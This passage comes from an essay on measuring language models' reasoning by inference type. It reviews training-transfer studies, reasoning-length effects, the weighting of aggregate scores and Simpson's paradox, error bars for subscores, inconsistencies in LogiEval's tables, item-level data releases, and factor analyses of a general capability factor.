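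More realistic tests better show whether training on one type of inference carries over to other tasks of that type. On the mystery stories of True Detective, which call for abduction, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.8 per cent without the extra training. With Llama-3.3-70B as teacher, the best deduction-trained version scored 26.2 and the best abduction-trained version 21.5. Cao and colleagues call this an "abduction paradox" and report the same order for Qwen3-8B. Yet their full results include an abduction-trained Qwen3-8B that scored 47.8, above both the untrained model (40.1) and the best deduction-trained version with the same teacher (42.8). Training on abductive puzzles evidently had no consistent effect on performance on abductive stories.

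Training can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to inference type. Qwen3-8B solved 79.7 per cent of the deductive puzzles before training. After it was trained to imitate deductive solutions from Llama-3.3-70B, it solved between 28 and 72 per cent, depending on the training method. Its score presumably fell because Llama-3.3-70B was worse at the puzzles, solving only 33 per cent.

### Four task families from one generator

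Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, controlled what the model had seen from the start. They built a small model of 107 million parameters and trained it from scratch on stories that a program had generated. Each story describes objects changing hands and people's family relationships, and can supply four kinds of task:

- Deductive: Alice gives a ball to Bob, Bob lends it to Carol, and Carol returns it. Who has the ball?
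- Abductive: the story leaves out the loan, so Carol returns a ball she never received. What is missing?
- Inductive: two or three examples show that a father's sister is an aunt. What is the relationship between two new people linked in the same way?
- Analogical: Ann is to Bea as Carl is to whom?

The researchers varied difficulty in two ways. Reasoning depth, from 1 to 10, is the number of events that affect the object in question. Environment complexity, from 1 to 6, controls how crowded the surroundings are, from one object and at most eight people to five objects and up to 25 people. Together they make a grid of 60 cells.

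The model's initial training used 3.2 million stories from the eight easiest cells, with depths up to 4 and complexities up to 2. Zhu and colleagues then tried 15 reinforcement learning recipes, each with 220,000 tasks spread over a different part of the grid. One recipe used only the eight easy cells, and another covered all 60.

An answer counted as correct only if the conclusion was right and the written steps matched the reference solution. On a deductive item, the model had to give the object's owner, holder and condition correctly after every event. The main measure was the share of items the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, and the gain was the change in that share after reinforcement learning.

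In cells that a recipe hadn't covered, gains in deduction, induction and analogy were about 50 to 70 per cent as large as in covered cells. Abductive performance in the uncovered cells was worse on average than before reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues tested this change separately for ten of the recipes, abduction fell significantly in six and rose significantly in none.

This looks like the stronger kind of dissociation, where the same training helps some types and harms another, but five of the six falls were small, between 0.7 and 4.8 percentage points. The sixth was 17.9 points and came from a recipe that covered every cell except the eight easy ones. The model had learned those cells in its initial training, so this fall reflects forgetting rather than a failure to extend a skill to harder problems.

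The comparison with induction and analogy is also less informative than it looks. Depth is the number of things that happen to an object, and questions about relatives don't depend on that. An inductive item at depth 10 has a longer story than one at depth 1, but its chain of relatives needn't be longer. So it's unsurprising that training on shallow stories also helped with family questions in deep ones.

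The remaining comparison is between deduction and abduction, which received unequal amounts of training. Each recipe had 140,000 deductive tasks, 60,000 abductive ones, and 10,000 each for induction and analogy. Zhu and colleagues gave deduction the most because they consider it the most common in practice, and gave induction and analogy little because depth and complexity affect them less. Abductive performance improved when they shifted the balance towards abduction, so abduction's smaller share of the training tasks may explain part of its weakness.

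The reward also affected abduction scores. Normally a correct answer earned 0.2 points, plus 0.8 if the steps were also right. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the model's first-attempt score on abduction fell below its level before reinforcement learning in both recipes they tried. Giving the steps a weight of just 0.2 prevented this drop. A developer who saw only the answer-only runs might attribute the drop to reinforcement learning itself rather than to the choice of reward.

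### What the paired types had in common

To see which types improved together, Zhu and colleagues also compared the gains of every pair of types in each of the 900 combinations of recipe and cell. The strongest correlations were between deduction and abduction and between induction and analogy. This could mean that reasoning relies on two underlying abilities, each covering two types.

The simpler explanation is that each pair shared its subject matter. Deductive and abductive items were both about objects changing hands, and inductive and analogical items were both about relatives. A model that gets better at tracking ownership will improve on both deductive and abductive items, whatever type of inference each requires. Zhu and colleagues attribute the correlations partly to these shared components.

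Gains in deduction and abduction were also only modestly correlated, at 0.40, so gains in one account for 16 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.62 among recipes that varied depth and fell to 0.17 among those that mixed depth and complexity. If the two types of inference had a fixed connection, the correlation should depend less on the choice of training stories.

The same confound affects the study's clearest crossover. One recipe covered shallow stories at every level of complexity, and another added deep but simple stories. On the first attempt, the recipe with deep stories scored 9.2 points higher on deduction but 2.5 points lower on induction and 3.5 lower on analogy. Deep stories give practice in following an object through many events, but they don't help with family trees, and they used up part of a fixed training budget. Zhu and colleagues trained each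 recipe only once and warn against relying on differences of a few points.

An experiment could separate the effect of inference type from that of subject by asking each type of question about both subjects. It would need deductive and abductive questions about relatives, and inductive and analogical questions about objects. An inductive question about objects might show several people "zorping" a ball and ask what zorping does to its ownership. If training on deductive questions about objects improved deduction about relatives more than it improved induction about objects, that would be evidence for an effect of type.

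### The same items on larger models

Zhu and colleagues also gave their test to existing language models, with three worked examples in each prompt. The table shows the percentage of items that some of these models and one of the researchers' own 107-million-parameter models got right.

| Model | Deduction | Abduction | Induction | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 26.2 | 74.6 | 64.9 |
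| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 26.5 | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.5 | 26.4 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.0 | 8.5 | 60.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.5 | 9.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| Small trained model | 55.9 | 23.5 | 75.9 | 82.3 |

The gap between deduction and abduction is large and appears in much newer models than those the syllogism study and UniADILR tested. It also persisted when the researchers varied the size of their own model from 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters. The largest version scored 65.5 per cent on deduction and 33.5 per cent on abduction.

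However, three leading models from different companies scored within 0.3 points of one another on abduction, which suggests a common obstacle in the test, possibly ambiguity. A gift and a sale both transfer an object, and the study's records of ownership don't distinguish them. If the story omits a sale, a gift may explain the remaining facts equally well. The checker accepts different descriptions of the same event, but if it treats gifts and sales as different events, it will mark some good explanations wrong.

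The strict marking may also contribute to the abductive gap. The reference solution for an abductive item works backwards and states the object's condition before and after every visible event, so a model that finds the missing event by reading forwards can still be marked wrong for its steps. The marking may have affected deduction too, since Qwen2.5-72B scored far below the smaller Qwen2.5 model on deduction but above it on induction. Reporting final-answer accuracy alongside the strict score would show how much of the abductive gap comes from the required steps.

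The inductive items raise the opposite problem for large models. GPT-5.4 can recall and apply the rule that a father's sister is an aunt without learning it from examples, so it may have scored 74.3 per cent with little induction.

### Longer reasoning and hidden rules

A different kind of intervention is to change how much a model reasons before answering. Developers train some language models, called *reasoning models*, to write a long chain of thought first. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared four reasoning models with four ordinary models on games whose rules the models had to infer from records of play.

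The games were chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. Each combined normal rules with special rules the researchers had invented. One chess piece, for instance, moved any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In the dice game, a roll whose sum was a prime number could beat everything else. The models had to state the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one.

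Most models got over 90 per cent of the normal rules right. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 per cent, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25 per cent. Special rules in the other games produced similar gaps.

Jin and colleagues divided the reasoning models' failures into three types. A breakdown error is pursuing the wrong intermediate question, a solving error is answering a useful one wrongly, and a summary error is stopping too early or too late. Solving errors made up around 80 per cent or more of the failures in every game. The most common kind was "math overuse", which means doing arithmetic on things like card suits and chess pieces, and it accounted for 40 to 61 per cent of failures. But arithmetic isn't always out of place in these games, since several of the special rules involve prime numbers or sums.

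They also offered a mathematical account in which each step of reasoning corrects part of the model's current error and adds some noise:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here α is how relevant the step is, and γ is how much the model updates on it. A misleading step has a negative α and increases the error. Jin and colleagues argue that error falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is an ideal length.

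That conclusion needs a further assumption, such as later steps being worse than earlier ones. Suppose every step has an α of 1 and a γ of 0.5, and the noise is independent with a variance of 1. An initial squared error of 16 then falls on average to 4.25, 1.31 and 0.58 after the first three steps, and settles near 0.33 without ever rising. Nothing in the equation is specific to induction either, so if it explains why long reasoning hurts, it should also apply to long deductions.

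Jin and colleagues didn't test deduction, so their results don't show that longer reasoning affects it differently from other types of inference. The models also differed in more than length of reasoning. Two of the four reasoning models, QwQ and the version of DeepSeek-R1 they used, had about 32 billion parameters, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. This difference in size can't explain every case, because the reasoning group also included OpenAI's much stronger o3.

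The repairs are better evidence about reasoning itself, because the researchers changed the instructions but kept the same models. They gave the models a template (identify the pieces or cards, propose rules, check them), worked examples that avoided needless arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Using all three raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 per cent. In most games the reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones, so whether reasoning helped or hurt induction depended on how well it was organised.

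### When reasoning helps induction

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LOGIDYNAMICS*, found the opposite on List Function, a dataset where models see how a hidden rule changes several lists of numbers and must apply it to a new list. DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.2 per cent, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, scored 69.2, and OpenAI's o1 scored 77.2. When the researchers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to propose rules, test them and revise them, it scored 69.6, about the same as R1. Reasoning may have helped here and not in chess because rules about lists of numbers suit a model that tends to use arithmetic.

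Newer reasoning models are also much better at finding hidden rules, as their rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3's games shows, so Jin and colleagues' results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Longer reasoning can still lower scores, and not only on induction. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested the same model with thinking on and off, which avoids comparing models of different sizes. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9 per cent on character-manipulation tasks with thinking on and 89.9 per cent with it off. Chain of thought also had mixed effects on the abductive items in AbductionBench. The same on-off comparison on matched deductive and inductive items would test directly whether reasoning affects the types differently.

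Zheng and colleagues' main experiment shows how easily such a test could go wrong. They compared answering directly, which they call "induction", with stating the underlying rule first and then applying it, which they call "abduction + deduction". *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) similarly treats writing a task description from examples as abduction. By Peirce's definitions that step is induction, so the labels describe methods of answering, not what the items demand.

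Most of the items were analogies, including word pairs, pictures and RAVEN, a set of visual pattern puzzles converted to symbols. The researchers also used List Function and SALT, a task in which models see examples and then translate sentences into an artificial language. The table gives average accuracy across the models tested.

| Task | Answer format | Direct answer | Rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
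| Word analogies | Multiple choice | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Word analogies | Free text | 23.4 | 24.9 |
| Picture analogies | Multiple choice | 38.9 | 53.9 |
| RAVEN | Multiple choice | 28.6 | 37.7 |
| RAVEN | Free text | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| List Function | Multiple choice | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| List Function | Free text | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| SALT | Multiple choice | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| SALT | Free text | 29.7 | 27.1 |

Stating the rule first helped on every multiple-choice test, and on the analogies it helped more with harder items. But it hurt performance on all three free-text tests where the model had to apply an exact rule. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models often state complex rules imprecisely and that a list of options helps them recover. Long explanations may also disrupt the pattern of examples that a model would otherwise continue.

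This effect of format could easily be mistaken for an effect of inference type. An evaluator who tested analogy with RAVEN in free text and induction with List Function in multiple choice would find that stating the rule first lowers the analogy score by 8 points and raises the induction score by 8. With the formats swapped, the analogy score would rise by 9 points and the induction score would fall by 3.

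## What an average score hides

Premise 4 is that aggregate accuracy hides differences between types of inference. How much it hides depends on how far the subscores differ and on the mix of items being averaged.

### The mix of items sets the weights

Aggregate accuracy A weights each subscore aᵢ by that type's share of the items, wᵢ:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … = Σ wᵢaᵢ

Usually nobody chooses how much weight each type of inference gets in the average. Benchmark builders collect the questions they can find, so if exam boards publish more deductive questions than analogies, deduction gets more weight.

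The weight given to each type of inference in an average score can decide which of two models ranks first. Suppose model X leads by 3 points on deduction and model Y leads by 9 points on abduction. On a test of only these two types, X ranks first if the deductive share, d, is above 75 per cent, because only then is 3d greater than 9(1 − d). X would therefore rank first on a benchmark with 80 per cent deductive items, and Y would rank first on one with 70 per cent. If X led on both types, it would rank first whatever the weights.

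Real benchmarks differ enough in their mix of items to affect scores and rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled items from 54 benchmarks, labelled each by subject and skill, and scored 15 models on sets of 1,000 items. It drew these sets in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of a popular general test. An average model's English score varied by 3.39 points depending on the mix. The order of 29.5 per cent of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sport. Neuhof and Benjamini's *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* also found that rankings on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, varied substantially by subject. Because these studies divide items by subject and broad skill, they do not show that the mix of inference types matters.

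Giving every group the same weight is also a choice. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a simple average over BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, counts a task about understanding sport as heavily as one about causal reasoning. Someone choosing a model for a particular job may want different weights. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* matched its items to the needs of an English legal chatbot, a different model came first than on a generic test. Readers can apply their own weights only if the subscores are published.

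In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose reporting a single number, Harmony, alongside the total score to measure how evenly performance is spread over a benchmark's subdomains. Across 19 benchmarks, they found that the total was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model was when Harmony was low. Readers can tell from Harmony that the subscores differ, but they would still need the subscores to know where.

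### Simpson's paradox

A system can even get a higher total score than another while doing worse on every type of inference. In this invented example, two evaluators each test one of the systems on 100 items, but use different mixes of inference types.

| | Deductive items | Abductive items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |
| System B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

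System A is better than System B at both deduction and abduction, but its total is 15 points lower because most of its items were abductive, and those were harder for both systems. If both tests had been half deductive and half abductive, A would have scored 77.5 per cent and B 70.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The overall fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, but within every age group it was higher in China.

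The reversal requires different weights for the two systems, so it can't happen when both answer the same items and the evaluator scores all of them. It can happen when companies publish results from their own tests, when an evaluator drops items that a system didn't answer, or when users send their hardest problems to the system they trust most. The same problem can affect comparisons between languages. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, more than half of the English MMLU is humanities and social science, while 76.1 per cent of its Korean counterpart is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower on the Korean test may just be worse at those subjects.

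### Seven models on LogiEval

The LogiEval benchmark has scores for all four types of inference. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*) built it from 6,235 questions in exams such as the US Law School Admission Test and the Chinese civil service exam. They tested seven reasoning models, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the percentage of each type that each model got right, with the number of questions in brackets.

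| Model | Deductive (3,681) | Inductive (1,214) | Abductive (961) | Analogical (379) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.16 | 81.49 | 77.32 | 89.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 77.62 | 84.03 | 86.94 | 83.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.21 | 80.69 | 82.68 | 87.85 |
| o4-mini | 74.70 | 84.06 | 87.67 | 86.17 |
| Grok 3 | 73.74 | 85.62 | 84.50 | 87.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.36 | 79.17 | 81.10 | 85.22 |
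| Qwen3-235B | 72.57 | 78.61 | 85.95 | 90.54 |

The paper's totals for these models are close, all between 78.74 and 81.41 per cent. But o4-mini leads DeepSeek-R1 by 10 points on abduction and trails it by 3 on deduction, as premise 4 would predict. No model beats another on all four types of inference, so the order of any two models depends on how the types are weighted.

In LogiEval, deduction was the weakest type for six of the seven models, whereas abduction was the weakest in most of the matched comparisons. This doesn't show that the models were better at abduction, because LogiEval doesn't match its types for difficulty and all its items are multiple choice. The type labels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 among their annotators, but the instructions they print with it are for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so the figure may not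 measure agreement about types.

Readers can check the totals against the type scores. For DeepSeek-R1, weighting each score by its number of items gives

(3,681 × 78.16 + 1,214 × 81.49 + 961 × 77.32 + 379 × 89.60) / 6,235 = 79.4

The published total is 81.41. The next table repeats this calculation for every model, then shows the average with the four types weighted equally. The last column uses another of the paper's breakdowns, by ten task formats such as syllogisms and odd-one-out questions.

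| Model | Published total | Types, by item count | Types, equal weights | Formats, by item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.41 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 80.77 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 79.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.34 | 79.4 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | 79.81 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Grok 3 | 79.59 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.06 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.74 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 82.5 |

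The published totals do not follow from the published scores for each inference type. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest published total, but Gemini leads when the type scores are weighted by item count. When they are weighted equally, o4-mini leads and DeepSeek-R1 falls to sixth.

Scores can legitimately change under equal weights, because equal weighting measures something different. But the two columns weighted by item count should match, since each item has one type and one format and both columns should give the model's overall accuracy. Instead, Qwen3 comes last by type and first by format, and its two scores differ by 5.6 points, or about 350 items. The format counts add up to ten more than the number of items, and Liu and colleagues set 65 items aside as worked examples, but neither is nearly enough to explain the gap. At least one of the breakdowns must contain errors, and the paper doesn't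 give enough information to tell which.

LogiEval's results therefore can't establish which of these models reasoned best. But subscores let readers check the total, and this benefit doesn't depend on what the types mean. If the paper had published only its totals, nobody could have noticed the problem.

### The precision of a subscore

Each subscore uses only part of the data, so it is less precise than the total. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error, which measures how much that share would typically vary from sample to sample, is

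SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At the average scores in LogiEval, that's about ±1.4 points for the 3,681 deductive items, ±2.2 for induction, ±2.3 for abduction and ±3.4 for the 379 analogical items. Halving an interval takes four times as many items. If a test of 100 items were divided equally among the four types, a model that scored 80 per cent on each type would have an interval of about ±16 points for each score.

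On analogy, Qwen3 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 0.9 points. If an evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the interval for that difference is ±4.3, so the result doesn't show which model was better. But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to fail on the same questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and finding the standard error of those differences, which requires both models' results on every question. If those results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink to about ±3.0. That is still too wide to separate these two models, but the method would help with larger gaps.

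More subscores also mean more chances to be misled. Seven models form 21 pairs, so comparing every pair on four types of inference takes 84 comparisons. Even if all the models were equally good at everything, about four of those comparisons would pass the usual 5 per cent test for a real difference. Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important groups in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

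All these intervals are too narrow if the questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions on each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get all of that passage's questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An abductive subscore based on 100 questions about ten mystery stories could have the same problem.

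When collecting more items is impractical, Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, suggest combining each group's own score with a prediction based on the model's results in other groups. Their method relies more on the prediction when a group is small. In their experiments, the combination gave more accurate estimates than either the score or the prediction alone. But it is less suited to testing whether inference types differ. If there were only a few analogy items, much of their estimated score would come from results on the other types, which could hide a real weakness in analogy.

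### Formats and hard items

Scores on LogiEval vary more by format than by type of inference. Averaged over the seven models, scores by type run from 75.9 per cent for deduction to 87.1 for analogy, a range of 11 points. Scores by format run from 64.5 for syllogisms to 98.0 for the "essential part" format, a range of 34.

The larger range comes partly from having ten groups instead of four, some of them tiny, such as "Essential part" with only 55 items. Weighting each group by its size gives a fairer comparison. The standard deviation, a typical distance from the overall average, is then 6.2 points for formats and 3.9 for types. So an average over all items hides more variation by format than by type, although both figures depend on breakdowns that contradict each other.

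Syllogisms don't account for deduction's low score. If all 308 of them are deductive, removing them raises the average deductive score only from 75.9 to about 77.0. The paper doesn't give scores for each combination of type and format, so readers can't make the same check for the other formats.

Liu and colleagues also built a harder subset, LogiEval-Hard, by running a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, three times on each question and keeping the 1,617 it usually got wrong. They write that abduction makes up 32 per cent of this subset. Since abduction is only 15 per cent of the whole benchmark and its average score is high, this would mean that the average hides a large group of very hard abductive questions.

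Their own table gives a different picture:

| Type | Share of all items | Share of hard items | Small model usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 59.0% | 49.6% | 21.8% |
| Inductive | 19.5% | 31.4% | 41.8% |
| Abductive | 15.4% | 14.8% | 24.9% |
| Analogical | 6.1% | 4.2% | 17.9% |

Abduction's share of the hard items is close to its share of the benchmark. Induction is the overrepresented type, and its 31.4 per cent is close enough to 32 to suggest that someone confused the labels for abduction and induction. The small model failed inductive items nearly twice as often as deductive ones, but the seven larger models averaged 6 points higher on induction than on deduction. If the labels are right, a subset built from one model's failures partly reflects that model's weaknesses.

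The hard subset raises more doubts about the main results. Gemini got 183 of the subset's 508 inductive items right. Even if it had answered all 706 other inductive items correctly, it would have scored only 73.2 per cent on induction, but the main table gives 84.03. The two tables must come from different runs or different labels, or one of them is wrong. This also makes Gemini's lead in the totals recalculated from the type scores doubtful.

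### Averages within a subscore

A subscore is itself an average, so it can hide differences between items of the same type. NIST found that a set of models averaged about 83 per cent on both word problems about simple tables and "Formal Fallacies", a task that asks whether an argument is valid. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table problems, but were less consistent on any single question in Formal Fallacies.

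In an extreme case, two systems could both average 83 per cent on a 100-question test, with the first always answering the same 83 questions correctly and the second having an 83 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would correct most of the second system's mistakes, provided that its attempts were independent, but none of the first system's.

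Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in an average score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared language models with compressed versions, which take up less memory. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in half of those 145, more than 7 per cent of the items had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a test of 198 questions, so about a third of the results changed. Exact ties are more likely on such a small test. If all 68 questions with changed results had been deductive, the deductive subscore would have stayed the same too.

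Results on individual items can also reveal that a subscore measures something other than what its name suggests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined a task from bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, that is meant to test basic deduction. In one item, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, so the solver should conclude that Emily is afraid of mice. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The differences between models' scores apparently reflected, in part, a tendency to pick certain animals rather than deduction.

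### Reporting every item

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues made the general case for publishing results item by item. One system they discussed classified faces as male or female with 90 per cent accuracy, but misclassified 34.5 per cent of women with darker skin and only 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin. Another outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening, but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital deciding whether to replace its radiologists or have them work alongside the system would want to know about those cases.

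They recommended that researchers break down results by features likely to affect performance, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and release every item with its labels and results. By one count they cite, only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results at the time.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* shows that releasing item-level data is practical on a large scale. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The paper also answers two objections. The first is that developers might train their models on published items. Evaluators can limit this by withholding some items, checking who gets access or delaying release. The second is that releasing the data takes extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they mainly have to convert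 and check files, although maintaining a shared archive takes continuing effort.

Item-level results are especially useful when scores are split by inference type, because people disagree about the labels. A reader who considers ARC puzzles abductive could relabel them and recalculate the subscores without rerunning any model. The same data would let someone find out which of LogiEval's tables is wrong.

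### Unfinished answers

A model can score zero on an item because it reasoned badly or because it reached the length limit before giving its answer. Yang and Hou separated these cases in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (July 2026). They gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 problems from MATH and 150 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to Chollet's grid puzzles. They limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and asked for the conclusion at the end.

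On the mathematics problems, 49 of Qwen's 450 answers reached the token limit without giving a conclusion, compared with 5 of DeepSeek's 300. None of the 750 answers to the science questions did. Ordinary scoring would count all 54 unfinished answers as wrong. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek, all five of its unfinished answers reached a conclusion, and three were right. They didn't rerun Qwen on the mathematics problems with the higher limit, so nobody knows how many of its 49 would have been right.

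The scoring program made mistakes too. By its count, DeepSeek was 7.9 points behind Qwen on mathematics. Yang and Hou then had three other language models review answers that the program might have wrongly rejected. When they counted only the answers that all three accepted, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

The review covered 70 of the 75 DeepSeek answers that hadn't received credit at the lower limit, but only 24 of Qwen's 77. Yang and Hou therefore warn against attributing the reversal to the scoring method alone. But 49 of the 53 unreviewed Qwen answers were unfinished and had no conclusion to review. Accepting the other four would have raised Qwen's score by only 0.9 points, so the missing reviews can't explain the reversal. The reviewers may still have made mistakes, since all three were language models and could share the same errors.

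A length limit could create a gap between inference types in the same way. If a model writes 3,000 tokens to compare explanations but 500 to check a syllogism, a limit of 2,048 tokens would lower its abductive subscore even if it would have chosen the right explanation. Evaluators can detect this by reporting the share of right, wrong and unfinished answers for each type and rerunning the unfinished items with a higher limit.

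## Whether separate scores say more than one general score

The first half of premise 5 is that separate scores by inference type provide information that the total doesn't. One objection is that models good at one thing tend to be good at everything. If so, a model's total predicts its four subscores, and publishing them adds little except noise.

### How factor analysis works

Psychologists faced the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, even when the tests had little in common. As Tucker-Drob (2009) recounts, Spearman showed that a model in which one unobserved ability affects performance on every test could closely reproduce the correlations between test scores. Psychologists call that ability the general factor, or g, and his work led to the method called factor analysis.

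In the simplest version, with every test rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is

score on test j = λⱼ × g + uⱼ

The loading λⱼ is the correlation between the test and the general factor. The last term covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this test needs. If one factor is enough to explain why the tests correlate, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.9 for deduction, 0.8 for abduction and 0.7 for analogy, deduction and abduction should correlate at 0.72, deduction and analogy at 0.63, and abduction and analogy at 0.56. In practice, analysts estimate the loadings from the correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which here is 81, 64 and 49 per cent, or 65 per cent on average.

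When two tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict, they share something besides g, and the analyst may add a second factor. Researchers often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data. Tucker-Drob notes that human tests cluster into several broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), episodic memory and processing speed. These abilities also correlate with one another, so a general factor can exist alongside narrower ones.

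### From three factors to one

Two early analyses of language models, from 2023 and 2024, found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variation, respectively.

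That study offers only weak evidence of a split by inference type. The two tasks labelled deductive had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28 on the reasoning factor, and Burnell and colleagues suggested that the factor might mainly represent inductive reasoning. But one of the two tasks came from bAbI, the puzzle collection in which a preference for certain animals helped to explain models' scores on a deduction task. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose answers follow from the stated facts, had a loading of 0.96 on the same factor. The statistical fit was also poor, with almost as many tasks as models.

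Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the Hugging Face website. All correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

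Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. That model failed, and only a combined factor for reading and knowledge emerged. They gave two reasons why their general factor might look stronger than the human one. The tests covered a narrower range of abilities and didn't measure spatial ability. Many also had hundreds or thousands of items, so random error did little to weaken the correlations.

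The general factor was just as prominent in newer data. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed scores from the company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

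They also gave ten models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an inductive task in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid of figures and picks the missing one. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2. This could be a sign of a separate inductive ability, but the samples are tiny. With ten models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.09 runs from −0.57 to 0.68, and the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 comes from only six models. The models also did worse with pictures than with text across the study's tests, so the low correlation may have more to do with reading images than with induction.

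### Release dates and the general factor

Comparing old and new models can by itself create a general factor. If every benchmark score rises with each generation, all the scores will correlate, even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. Krakauer (2026) measured the size of this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

The dataset covered 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, and 19 of them had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond. Krakauer used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

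Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share dropped to 77 per cent. To put that in perspective, if K benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five benchmarks were unrelated, the general factor would explain 20 per cent of the variance in their scores. If every pair had a correlation of 0.71, it would explain 77 per cent. The average correlation was 0.71 after the adjustment for progress over time. That progress had inflated the general factor, but most of the factor remained after the adjustment.

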